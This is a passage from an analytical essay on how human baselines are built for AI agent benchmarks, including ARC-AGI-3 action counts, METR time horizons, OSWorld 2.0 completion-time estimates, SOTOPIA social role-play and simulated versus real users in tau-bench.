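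The two-person rule also lets some very hard tasks through. If only one person in nine can solve a task, the chance that at least two of nine testers solve it is about 26%. More than 300 candidate tasks failed the test, so a fair number of those kept may have passed by luck.

### Pay, time and expertise

LeGris and colleagues paid workers $10 for five puzzles, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen one and described the solution adequately. The ARC-AGI-2 testers received an attendance fee and $5 for every task they solved in a 90-minute session. The second scheme rewards people for abandoning a hard task and moving on to an easier one, although it looks like the stronger incentive. The trials differ in too many other ways to show how much the incentive to switch tasks lowered the scores.

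ARC-AGI-3's developers kept a similar scheme, paying participants a fee of $115 to $140 plus $5 per solved game. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a few participants rushed through the games and dropped the harder ones, and that the developers excluded those sessions. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure people who are trying, but it makes the baseline less representative of everyone who was paid to take part.

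Time limits seem to have mattered less. The developers asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them at 30. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 for successful ones, so most people who failed had stopped long before the limit. More patience or a better reason to persist might have helped them more than extra time, which would probably have helped few of them.

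Whether to test novices or experts depends on what the score is for. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how efficiently someone learns an unfamiliar game, so it tested members of the public who had never seen the games and gave each person one attempt, since practice would have distorted the measurement. The case for testing novices is weaker for office software, because most people an agent might replace or assist already know their programs. OSWorld tested students who were new to the software, while studies of human completion time often use experts.

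### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

Every AI score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on human action counts, because the scoring uses the squared ratio of human to agent actions on each level. The counts come from tests in San Francisco, where ten people tried each game. The developers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished all of it.

A level's baseline is the upper median of the action counts of people who finished it, so those who failed don't affect it. For example, if only four of ten players finish a level, using 60, 80, 100 and 150 actions (invented numbers), the baseline is 100. On the benchmark's scale, with the level cap of 1.15, those four would score 1.15, 1.15, 1 and 0.44, and the other six would score 0, for an average of about 0.37. An AI score of 100% therefore means roughly that the agent matches the typical successful player, who on a hard level may be much better than the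 typical participant.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which sum to 15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first four levels and fails the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. If it needs twice as many actions as the baseline on those four levels, it scores 17%. A second cap keeps an agent from making up for an unfinished level with very efficient play on the others.

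Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. People had at most half an hour. The action count is a fair measure of how much someone has to explore, but it leaves out thinking time and money.

The AI's testing conditions have changed scores even more than the choices above. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored up to 99.9% with a harness that preserves its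 reasoning. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

The human baseline was the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference came from a change in the AI's score. The second set-up is arguably fairer, since the human players could remember their thinking from a minute earlier. Under either set-up, the result is a reversal from March 2026, when leading models scored below 1%.

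### The objection to comparing people with AI

Some researchers think better human baselines would improve the wrong measurement. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) criticizes benchmarks that compare an AI working alone with a person working alone and treat a task as solved once the AI does better. Developers work toward what benchmarks reward, so these comparisons steer them toward systems that replace workers instead of making them more productive. Kulveit and colleagues would rather measure how much more a person can achieve with the AI than without it. They propose measuring the quality of the joint work, what the person learns, whether they trust the AI to the right degree, and how smoothly the two communicate.

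The argument about incentives rests mostly on economic theory, and it's hard to know how much changing benchmarks would change the products. The claim that solo tests miss useful skills is easier to support. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and co-authors in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the human-AI team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. OSWorld gives a small example of a missed skill. When an instruction to align "the first textbox" is ambiguous, a good assistant might ask what the user meant, but OSWorld has no user to answer, so the agent has to guess.

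Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests as a fast, cheap first screen, use simulated people to refine how an AI collaborates, and save trials with real participants mainly for systems close to release. They also accept that human participants vary in skill and motivation, which makes team results noisy and hard to reproduce.

The unaided comparison is also worth keeping because a team score is hard to interpret without it. Suppose people complete 70% of a set of tasks alone, an AI completes 86% alone, and the two together complete 85%. The AI's help raises people's score by 15 points, but their help does not raise the AI's. A researcher who measured only the team would see neither fact. When an agent will run unattended, its solo score is also the one that reflects how people will use it.

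The solo comparison is also cheaper, because developers can collect an unaided human baseline once and compare every later model with it, as long as the tasks stay the same. A team trial needs new participants for each model, because people who have already done the tasks would do better the second time regardless of which AI they worked with.

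## Human completion time as a measure of difficulty

Once agents pass the human success rate on a benchmark, as they have on OSWorld, that rate becomes a much less useful measure of difficulty. Developers can write harder tasks, but if skilled people complete nearly all of them, a five-minute task and a five-hour task will both have a human success rate near 100%. Completion time distinguishes these tasks and has no upper limit. It also gives tasks from different benchmarks a common unit, provided that similar people attempt them.

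### METR's time horizon

The best-known scale of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help. *HCAST* (Rein, Becker and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. People skilled in these fields attempted the tasks under the same conditions as the agents. Their 563 attempts took more than 1,500 hours in total, and the tasks took them from about a minute to more than eight hours each.

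In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) combined 97 of these tasks with 66 very short ones and seven long research problems. The people they timed had about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to an unusually slow attempt than the ordinary average does. If two people finish a task in 40 and 90 minutes, the geometric mean is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 65.

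METR's times exclude failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If three more people had tried the task in the example and given up after three hours, it would still count as a one-hour task, even though most of the people who tried it couldn't do it in three. The times for METR's hardest tasks are therefore probably shorter than a typical professional would need. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human time to use, so they estimated one.

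Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures. The chance that the agent completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = β × log₂(h / t)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, x is 0 and the chance is 50%.

If an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a four-hour task is two doublings longer than its horizon, so x = 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 and p = 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. On a 15-minute task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon, the chance of success is about 77%. The agent reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less, so the 60-minute horizon is far too long for anyone who needs dependable work. The 60 minutes are also a person's working time, and the agent itself may take five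 minutes or five hours.

In early 2025, the best model's time horizon was about 50 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The long tasks matter because a horizon longer than nearly all the tasks in the set is an extrapolation.

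Human completion time predicted success well on METR's original tasks, where its logarithm accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success across models. However, these tasks are all software work or short reasoning problems, which an agent can mostly do by reading and writing text.

### OSWorld 2.0's longer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* extends the use of human completion time to ordinary computer work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld.

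In one task, the user wants to claim expenses for a conference trip. The agent has to look up account codes in a policy document, collect receipts from an inbox and compare them with charges in a bank account. The form also needs an employee number, which appears only in an earlier claim. One agent took 493 steps across five applications and submitted the claim, but it got some details of the daily allowance wrong and left a few images out of the attachments. It scored 0.76.

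The developers run their own versions of 31 websites to avoid the broken links and redesigned pages that damaged the original OSWorld. In some tasks, new emails or chat messages change the requirements while the agent is working. In others, the agent can question a simulated user, an LLM given certain facts about the task. The developers also check some tasks for harmful side effects, separately from the score.

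OSWorld 2.0 has two main scores. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent's result passes, and a task has 27.25 checkpoints on average. Binary completion is the share of tasks finished in full, so the expense claim counts as a failure. Epoch AI uses binary completion for its chart of OSWorld 2.0 results.

An agent can pass most checkpoints but complete few tasks. If each task had 27 independent checkpoints and an agent had a 95% chance of passing each one, it would complete only 0.95²⁷ ≈ 25% of tasks. Real checkpoints are not independent, since one early mistake can cause an agent to fail several, but a few small errors can still keep binary completion low.

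The table shows some of the results at release, with a limit of 500 steps.

| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |
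| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 finished about 50% more tasks than GPT-5.5, but their partial scores are only about five points apart. A developer who published only the partial score would hide most of the difference in finished tasks.

Scores have risen much higher since then. On December 5, 2026, the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard on the website of Snorkel AI, the benchmark's data partner, ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with 44.33% binary completion and a partial score of 77.67%. Another row for the same model, with the same reasoning effort and type of tool, lists 31.43% binary completion, with no explanation for the difference. Completing 43 of 97 tasks gives 44.33%, but no whole number of tasks out of 108 does, so the better run probably left some tasks out. If the other 11 counted as failures, the score would be 39.8%.

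Steel.dev warns against close comparisons of these newer scores. The June and August releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading, and OpenAI and Google report results on a subset that works offline. Anthropic reports 41.7% binary completion for Claude Fable 5.1, but with modified tasks and grading. The lowest of these scores for Opus 5 at full effort, 31.43%, is still about 1.5 times the best score at release.

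Agents may now also take less time than people. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of response times, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%. A person would take an estimated 1.6 hours. But Steel.dev lists the 72.6% as a partial score, so the 40 minutes include many attempts that didn't finish the task.

### Where the 1.6 hours come from

OSWorld's two-minute median came from timing students as they worked, but the human times in OSWorld 2.0 are much closer to estimates. According to its appendix, two annotators "independently timed" each task, but each gave a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes or two to five hours. In its main text, *OSWorld 2.0* describes the result as an estimated completion time for a skilled user. The results include no human success rate or stopwatch times, even though annotators completed every task during quality control.

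The researchers replaced each range with its midpoint and took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. For example, if one annotator chose one to two hours and the other two to five hours, the midpoints would be 90 and 210 minutes, and the task's time would be

√(90 × 210) = 137 minutes

Although this figure is given to the minute, a person might need anywhere from one to five hours. The median is also slightly uncertain. When the researchers sorted the tasks by time and split them in the middle, the dividing line was 90 minutes.

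The researchers describe the tasks as about 48 times longer than those in the original OSWorld. That ratio compares estimated times for skilled users on the new tasks with measured times for students who were new to the software on the original ones. Skilled users would probably have done the original tasks in less than two minutes, so the ratio for them may be larger. The new tasks are far longer even allowing for any plausible error in the estimates. Errors matter more for comparisons within the benchmark, because they could easily put a task in the wrong time band.

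### Completion by time band

*OSWorld 2.0* includes a table of binary completion for four models, split into five bands of estimated human time. The table leaves out Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent at release.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
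| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No model finished any task longer than 163 minutes. This is weak evidence of a hard limit, because only 17 tasks were that long and the models finished few tasks of any length. A model with a 14% chance of completing any task, regardless of length, would fail all 17 about 8% of the time. All four models scored zero on these tasks, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four can fail the same unusually difficult task.

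The results also depend on where the last cut falls. The researchers first divided the tasks into quarters, then split the band with the longest tasks again because it contained too many. Without that extra cut, this band would have 38 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 finished one and Sonnet 4.6 finished two.

The wider comparison is more convincing. GPT-5.5 finished 14 of the 70 tasks below 137 minutes and one of the 38 tasks above that length. If length made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur about 1% of the time. Below 137 minutes, the number it finished falls only from six of 25 tasks to four of 24, which chance could easily explain.

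The benchmark can't measure a 50% time horizon, as METR defines it, for any of these four models, because none of them finishes half the tasks even in the shortest band. Estimating one from the curve would mean guessing how the models perform on tasks much shorter than most of those in the set. Partial scores don't solve this, because passing half the checkpoints on every task is different from finishing half the tasks.

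### Tasks that are easy for people

*OSWorld 2.0* finds that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for agents, but tasks that are easy for people are often still hard for agents. It classifies a task as easy for people if its estimated human completion time is under 30 minutes, and hard if it is over two hours. For agents, it averages the partial scores of five models and classifies a task as easy if the average is above 0.7, and hard if it is below 0.3.

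Of the tasks that are hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of tasks of medium length and 44.4% of tasks that are easy for people. Only 11.1% of the easy tasks were also easy for agents. The paper doesn't state the number of tasks in each group beside these percentages, but they fit 38 hard tasks, 61 medium ones and nine easy ones, which add up to 108. The result for easy tasks therefore rests on just nine tasks, of which one was easy for agents, four were medium and four were hard.

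The threshold for agents is also demanding. The five models appear to include MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which average around 0.22 on the whole benchmark. If those two score 0.2 on a task and the other three score a perfect 1, the average is

(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.68

and the task does not count as easy. The researchers describe their thresholds as illustrative, and a comparison using only the strongest model could look quite different. The nine tasks are good evidence that a short human time doesn't guarantee an easy task for an average agent. They can't show how common such tasks are.

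The researchers' explanation is plausible. In one hotel-booking task, a pop-up moves around the screen, and the user has to close it before continuing. A person does this without much thought. An agent that works from screenshots clicks where the screenshot showed the close button, but by then the pop-up has moved. Agents have a similar problem when checking an edited video, because they usually look at separate frames and can miss the timing of a transition.

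Even here, the difficulty depends on how the agent works. Six tasks have screens that change continuously, and GPT-5.5 completed half of them, a much higher rate than on the benchmark as a whole. In one, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, it wrote a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. The researchers rightly don't count this as evidence that it can react to a moving screen. But the script is as relevant as quick reactions for predicting whether the agent will succeed.

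### Counting steps

Another way to measure a task's length is to count the actions it needs. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) does this for all 369 tasks in the original OSWorld. Working from verified solutions, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang recorded the fewest actions, such as clicks, text entries and keyboard commands, that a person would consider necessary for each task.

Epoch AI used these counts to describe the benchmark. The median task needs six steps. In one example, the agent must fill the background layer of an image, already open in GIMP, with green. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps, and 5% need more than 50. Grading multiple-choice exam papers and entering the scores in a spreadsheet takes 104 steps.

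Abhyankar and colleagues also marked which actions a person could carry out from the same view of the screen. Someone filling in a form can see several boxes at once and complete them all before looking again. An agent that takes a new screenshot and calls its model after every click repeats work it could have done once. The annotations give two reference counts for each task, the number of single actions and the number of groups.

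They compared these counts with the published trajectories of 16 agents and found that even the leading ones took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They also proposed a weighted efficiency score, which gives less credit for wasteful runs. The best agent completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored only 15.6% for efficiency. If only successful runs contributed to that score, they earned about 38% of full credit on average, roughly what an agent would earn by taking 2.7 times the reference number of steps.

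Despite its name, OSWorld-Human uses the shortest route that informed annotators could find as its reference, not a record of what people actually did. Real users also open the wrong menu and have to go back. ARC-AGI-3's action counts come from real players and include their false starts. An agent that takes 2.7 times the OSWorld-Human minimum might be much closer to an ordinary user, particularly one who has never opened GIMP. OSWorld-Human shows how much more efficient agents could be, but comparing them with people would require recordings of people.

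Step counts are also an unreliable guide to time. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks. Agent S2 took 50 steps and over 40 minutes to create a user account with restricted access, while GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long. Most of the time went to calls to large models. GTA1 generates several possible actions at each step and has a model choose among them, which is slow. Later steps also take up to three times as long as early ones because the agent sends the model the whole history of the task each time.

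Both agents date from 2025, and newer ones may be much faster. Developers have also changed what counts as a step. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls in 103 steps when it could send several actions at once. With one action per step, it averaged 191 of each. Which version looks more efficient depends on whether one counts steps or tool calls, so a comparison with a human count has to state which unit it uses.

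### When human time misleads

A person's completion time includes time spent learning the software, and this was probably true of many of the students' slowest attempts at OSWorld. An agent whose model was trained on GIMP's manual doesn't have to search through the menus in the same way. If a student spent most of a 15-minute task looking for the right command, that task may be no harder for the agent than one that took a student two minutes.

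Kwa and colleagues found that this effect can be large among professionals. On a small set of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The contractors were competent, but they first had to learn how the code worked. If that ratio held for every task, an agent with a one-hour horizon by contractors' times would have a horizon of only 3 to 12 minutes by maintainers' times, with no change in its ability.

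The agents' performance on these issues fit the contractors' times better. This makes sense because an agent new to a project also has to learn it. Contractors' times are therefore reasonable for predicting whether an agent will succeed, but they are a poor guide to how much time the agent would save a maintainer, who could have fixed the problem in a few minutes.

Human completion time can overstate how difficult a task is for an agent that can write scripts, mainly when the work is repetitive. A person editing a spreadsheet by hand takes longer with every extra cell, but an agent can use the same short script for 30 cells or 3,000. This could affect many tasks in OSWorld, since Epoch AI found that many of them can be scripted. Some people can write scripts too, and their times would be closer to the agent's.

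*OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, direct file edits or API calls in 77 of the 108 tasks, and worked mainly through the visible interface, as a person would, in five. Opus 4.7 worked mainly through the interface in 29 tasks, so the same human completion time may predict success differently even for two strong agents.

A script can also make a task harder to complete correctly. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Someone working in the spreadsheet program would probably have noticed the mistake. Human completion time reflects neither the shortcut nor the new risk.

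Learning time and repetitive work make some tasks look harder for agents than they are, while moving screens and video make others look easier. Human time can still predict average success well across many varied tasks, as it did for METR, but it's much less reliable for a single task or a benchmark with an unusual mix of tasks. OSWorld 2.0 already labels each task with the kinds of difficulty it contains. Its two estimated time ranges per task are too rough to test whether those labels predict agents' failures better than time alone, but recorded times from several skilled users could make that test possible.

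## People and models in the same social role-play

Completion time is a poor measure of a conversation's difficulty, since a buyer who accepts the asking price finishes sooner than one who bargains well. The role-play benchmark SOTOPIA compares people with models by scoring how each conversation went. Its human trial dates from 2023, and no published trial appears to have repeated it with 2026 models.

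### How an episode works

Zhou and colleagues built SOTOPIA from 90 scenarios and 40 characters, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers corrected. Each character has an age, an occupation, a personality, a set of values and a secret. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks.

Players never see the other character's goal, and the relationship between the two characters determines how much of the other's profile they see. Strangers see none of it. Acquaintances see the name, occupation and some public information. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the secrets.

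The players take turns. On each turn, a player can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, a limit the researchers chose because people could normally finish most of the tasks within it. A judge then scores each player on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | how far the player achieved the private goal |
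| Believability | 0 to 10 | whether the behavior was natural and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | whether the player learned something new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | whether the relationship improved or suffered |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | what the player gained or lost |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | whether the player gave away a secret |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | whether the player broke a norm or a law |

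The overall score is the plain average of the seven dimension scores. Two dimensions have a maximum of 0, two have a maximum of 5, and the other three have a maximum of 10, so the highest possible average is 40 / 7, or about 5.7. An overall score of 3.9 is therefore closer to the maximum than it would be on a 10-point scale. Comparisons with people mostly use the goal score, which ranges from 0 to 10.

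### Choosing tasks that were hard for GPT-4

Zhou and colleagues couldn't afford to have people play all 450 tasks, so they chose 20 and called them SOTOPIA-hard. They started from the scores of four models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and MPT, and estimated the difficulty of each task for GPT-4 as

difficulty = (mean + 3 SD for all models) − (mean − 3 SD for GPT-4)

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The first bracket estimates the best score that any model could get, and the second estimates GPT-4's worst. Neither estimate may go beyond the limits of the scale.

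As an invented example, suppose the best estimated score on a task is 9, and GPT-4 averages 7 with an SD of 0.5. Its worst estimated score is 5.5, so the difficulty is 3.5. If GPT-4 had the same average with an SD of 2, its worst estimated score would be 1 and the difficulty would be 8. The method therefore selects tasks on which GPT-4's scores vary widely, as well as tasks on which they are low on average.

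This choice favors the people in the trial, because the researchers looked for GPT-4's weaknesses and not for tasks that people find hard. Having GPT-4 play new conversations in the trial reduced the bias, since bad luck in the earlier ones would not have carried over, though a consistent weakness such as poor bargaining would have. The other models also tended to struggle in these scenarios, so the tasks aren't hard only for GPT-4. But nobody tested people on the other 430 tasks. GPT-4 averaged 7.62 for goal completion across the whole benchmark, with other models as partners, and the trial can't show whether people would have done better.

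### The 2023 trial

People played the characters through a chat interface, without knowing whether their partner was a person or GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues collected 20 conversations between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4. Human raters and GPT-4 both scored the conversations. GPT-4 was used as a judge because its goal scores had matched those of human raters fairly well.

| Player scored | Partner | Goal, GPT-4 as judge | Goal, human raters | Relationship, GPT-4 as judge | Social rules, GPT-4 as judge |
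|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | person | 4.85 | 5.25 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Person | GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Person | person | 6.15 | 6.05 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

With GPT-4 as judge, both groups of people achieved significantly more of their goals than GPT-4 did. They had no clear advantage on the other dimensions, and GPT-4 was about as believable as they were.

The first and last rows make the fairest comparison because the partner in both is a person. In these rows, people lead GPT-4 by 1.30 points when GPT-4 is the judge but by only 0.80 when humans rate, and the researchers don't mark the smaller lead as significant. This weakens the usual summary that people beat GPT-4, though both sets of scores favor people.

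The sample was also small. Every average reported from GPT-4's judging is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests that each covers 20 scores. (With 40 scores, about half of the averages should fall between those multiples.) If the human raters' averages also cover 20 players each, a lead of 0.80 would be significant in an ordinary t-test only if the scores had a standard deviation below about 1.25. Goal scores on a scale from 0 to 10 could easily vary more than that.

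### How people bargained

One task is the sale of a new Samsung Galaxy S8 phone, which the seller has advertised for $650. The seller's private target is $610 and the buyer's is $454. Both players face a penalty for a price much worse than their target and get a bonus for a better one.

As the buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened with an offer of exactly $454. A seller has little reason to accept less than the buyer has already offered. A person in the same role first pointed out that a private sale comes without a store's warranty. The seller came down to $620 and let slip that this was slightly above the target. The buyer then offered $400, arguing that nobody could be sure the phone was new or unmodified. According to Zhou and colleagues, people who bargained like this often agreed on a price below $454.

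People were also more persistent. When two characters had to choose music, GPT-4 tended to suggest a compromise in which each would hear a few songs, while people kept pressing for their own choice. They averaged 16.8 words per turn, compared with 45.5 for GPT-4. Before answering, GPT-4 usually restated what the other player had said, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to training that made it overly helpful.

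These examples make the human lead plausible, but they also show that the goal score rewards refusing to compromise over music if the partner gives in. Among real friends, that refusal might be a bad habit, and only the relationship score could reflect any harm to the friendship.

The players also had nothing at stake, since nobody in the trial needed a phone, had to pay for one, or would meet the seller again. It isn't clear how this affects the scores. Someone playing an art student with a $454 target may bargain harder than usual because a rude offer has no consequences, or may give up early because the savings aren't real. The trial shows how well people can act out an assigned goal in text. Measuring how well they pursue their own goals would require real purchases or disputes.

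### The partner's effect on the score

Either player can cause a conversation to fail. In one SOTOPIA scenario, two characters try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Llama 2 repeatedly failed to answer GPT-4's questions, even after GPT-4 pointed this out, and both missed their goal. Zhou and colleagues also found across the benchmark that a weak partner could lower a stronger model's score.

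It's less clear how much the partner matters on the hard tasks. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) paired GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on the hard tasks, and GPT-4 got an average goal score of 5.89, again with GPT-4 as judge. That is about one point above its score with human partners, a difference almost as large as the human lead in the trial. But human raters gave GPT-4 the same 5.25 in both studies. The task sets also differ, since Wang and colleagues describe SOTOPIA-hard as 14 of the 90 scenarios.

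One remedy is to have every player face the same range of partners. He, Zhou and Sap (2026) did this in *SOCIALGYM* with ten models and 22 social games, such as Werewolf and Prisoner's Dilemma, where the rules decide who wins. Each model played every role against the others. No model was best at everything, and performance depended heavily on the role. In Resistance, where hidden spies try to sabotage a team's missions, GPT-5-mini was the best model on the honest side but only average as a spy. The tournament shows how to control for the partner, but it had no human players and so doesn't provide a human baseline.

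### Newer models and the old baseline

Current models score much higher on SOTOPIA-hard than the people did in 2023. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, neither of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. The models' average goal scores ranged from 7.92 to 8.66, depending on the model and set-up, compared with 6.15 for people playing with people.

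This doesn't establish that the models have overtaken people, because almost everything else changed too. The partner and the judge were both GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The test covered 70 tasks (five pairs of characters in each of 14 scenarios), while the human trial covered 20. Other studies use different setups; *One Model, All Roles* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5-Chat as the judge, so its scores aren't directly comparable with either set.

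One task, in which the buyer wants some tiles for about $14, gives more reason for caution. In Chen and colleagues' ordinary set-ups, the models opened below $14 in only two of 60 episodes. They did so in ten of 30 episodes in a new set-up, which runs the conversation through the interface that models use for software tools and lets them keep their earlier reasoning. All ten of those buyers got the tiles, but they paid between $14.50 and $16 and still scored about 8 for goal completion. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the buyer reached the target price. Opening at or above the target, the habit that cost GPT-4 money in 2023, is also still common. The researchers picked this task because the new set-up helped there, so the increase in low opening offers is probably larger than on a typical task.

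Chen and colleagues also tested models as buyers on CraigslistBargain, a separate set of price negotiations, with a newer model as the seller. The buyers reached their target price in 2% to 29% of episodes. No people played the buyer, so it is unclear whether the models bargained poorly or the targets were unrealistic.

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) comes closest to providing a newer human baseline. The same two characters meet in 40 consecutive episodes, and the players are given a memory of the earlier ones. People played with an LLM partner and kept high goal scores throughout. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 got worse as the full record of past conversations grew. When the models received a short summary of each episode instead, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 stayed near the top of the scale.

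Goel and Zhu then wrote five harder scenarios that depend on earlier episodes. The scores of the models with summaries dropped to between 6.6 and 6.9, while people did as well as before. One scenario is a trivia night where a player needs an answer from a friend on the opposing team. The person reminded the friend of having helped with a question before, and got the answer. This is good evidence that people made better use of a shared history than the models of 2024. But it has the same bias as SOTOPIA-hard, since the researchers wrote the five scenarios after the models had done well on the ordinary ones. It is also weak evidence about models released since, which may handle long histories much better.

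*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still reports the 2023 result in the present tense, stating that people do significantly better than the best model, which it names as GPT-4. This accurately describes the trial, but the trial did not include the models of 2026.

### Simulated and real partners

Most social benchmarks now use a model as the partner. Models are cheap, but they may be easier to deal with than people. The best evidence on whether they are comes from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which an LLM normally plays the customer and the agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order.

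Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who acted out the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. That was the highest figure among 31 simulators, so luck probably contributed to it, but the general direction is clear.

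The simulated customers were more forthcoming and polite than people. A person might open by asking for help with a return under the name Sarah, while a simulator would often give the full name, email address, order number and date at once. About 29% of people's turns were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. An agent that deals only with such simulated customers gets little practice at extracting missing information or calming someone down.

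Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a less uniform pattern on τ-bench's retail tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the model that played the customer moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from never to always. The simulated average across the levels is therefore 50%. With people in the United States playing the customer, the average was 45.2%. The rates at individual levels differed by 15.1 points on average, but errors in opposite directions partly canceled out in the overall averages.

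On tasks that the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Part of this difference comes from the method, because an agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Some of these tasks were therefore easier than the simulator results suggested. The evidence that the simulator overstated the agent's success on other tasks is more convincing. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

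The agent's success rate also varied among real partners. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

It's unclear how far any of this applies to SOTOPIA, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended social interaction. A τ-bench customer wants the agent to succeed, while a SOTOPIA partner often has a conflicting goal. GPT-4o doesn't always give in when it plays the partner. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, the player invites someone on a weekend trip, and no version of either model got the partner to accept the original invitation. The participants in both τ-bench studies were also acting out instructions, not making requests about real orders.

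Making simulators more realistic may be difficult. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, some of its behavior became more humanlike, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

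SOTOPIA's human baseline depends on both the player and the partner, so separating their effects would require people in both roles. Researchers could draw 20 tasks at random and run each with two people, with two copies of a model, and with a person and a model in each of the two possible role assignments. Sixty of these conversations would involve people, the same number as in 2023. Detecting a lead of less than a point would probably take more tasks.

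## Experts re-judging the verdicts of scripted checkers

On computer tasks, scripted checkers usually score the agents, so a comparison with people is only as reliable as the checkers' verdicts. People can test those verdicts by reviewing recorded trajectories and deciding for themselves whether the agent did what the user asked.

### 1,302 web trajectories

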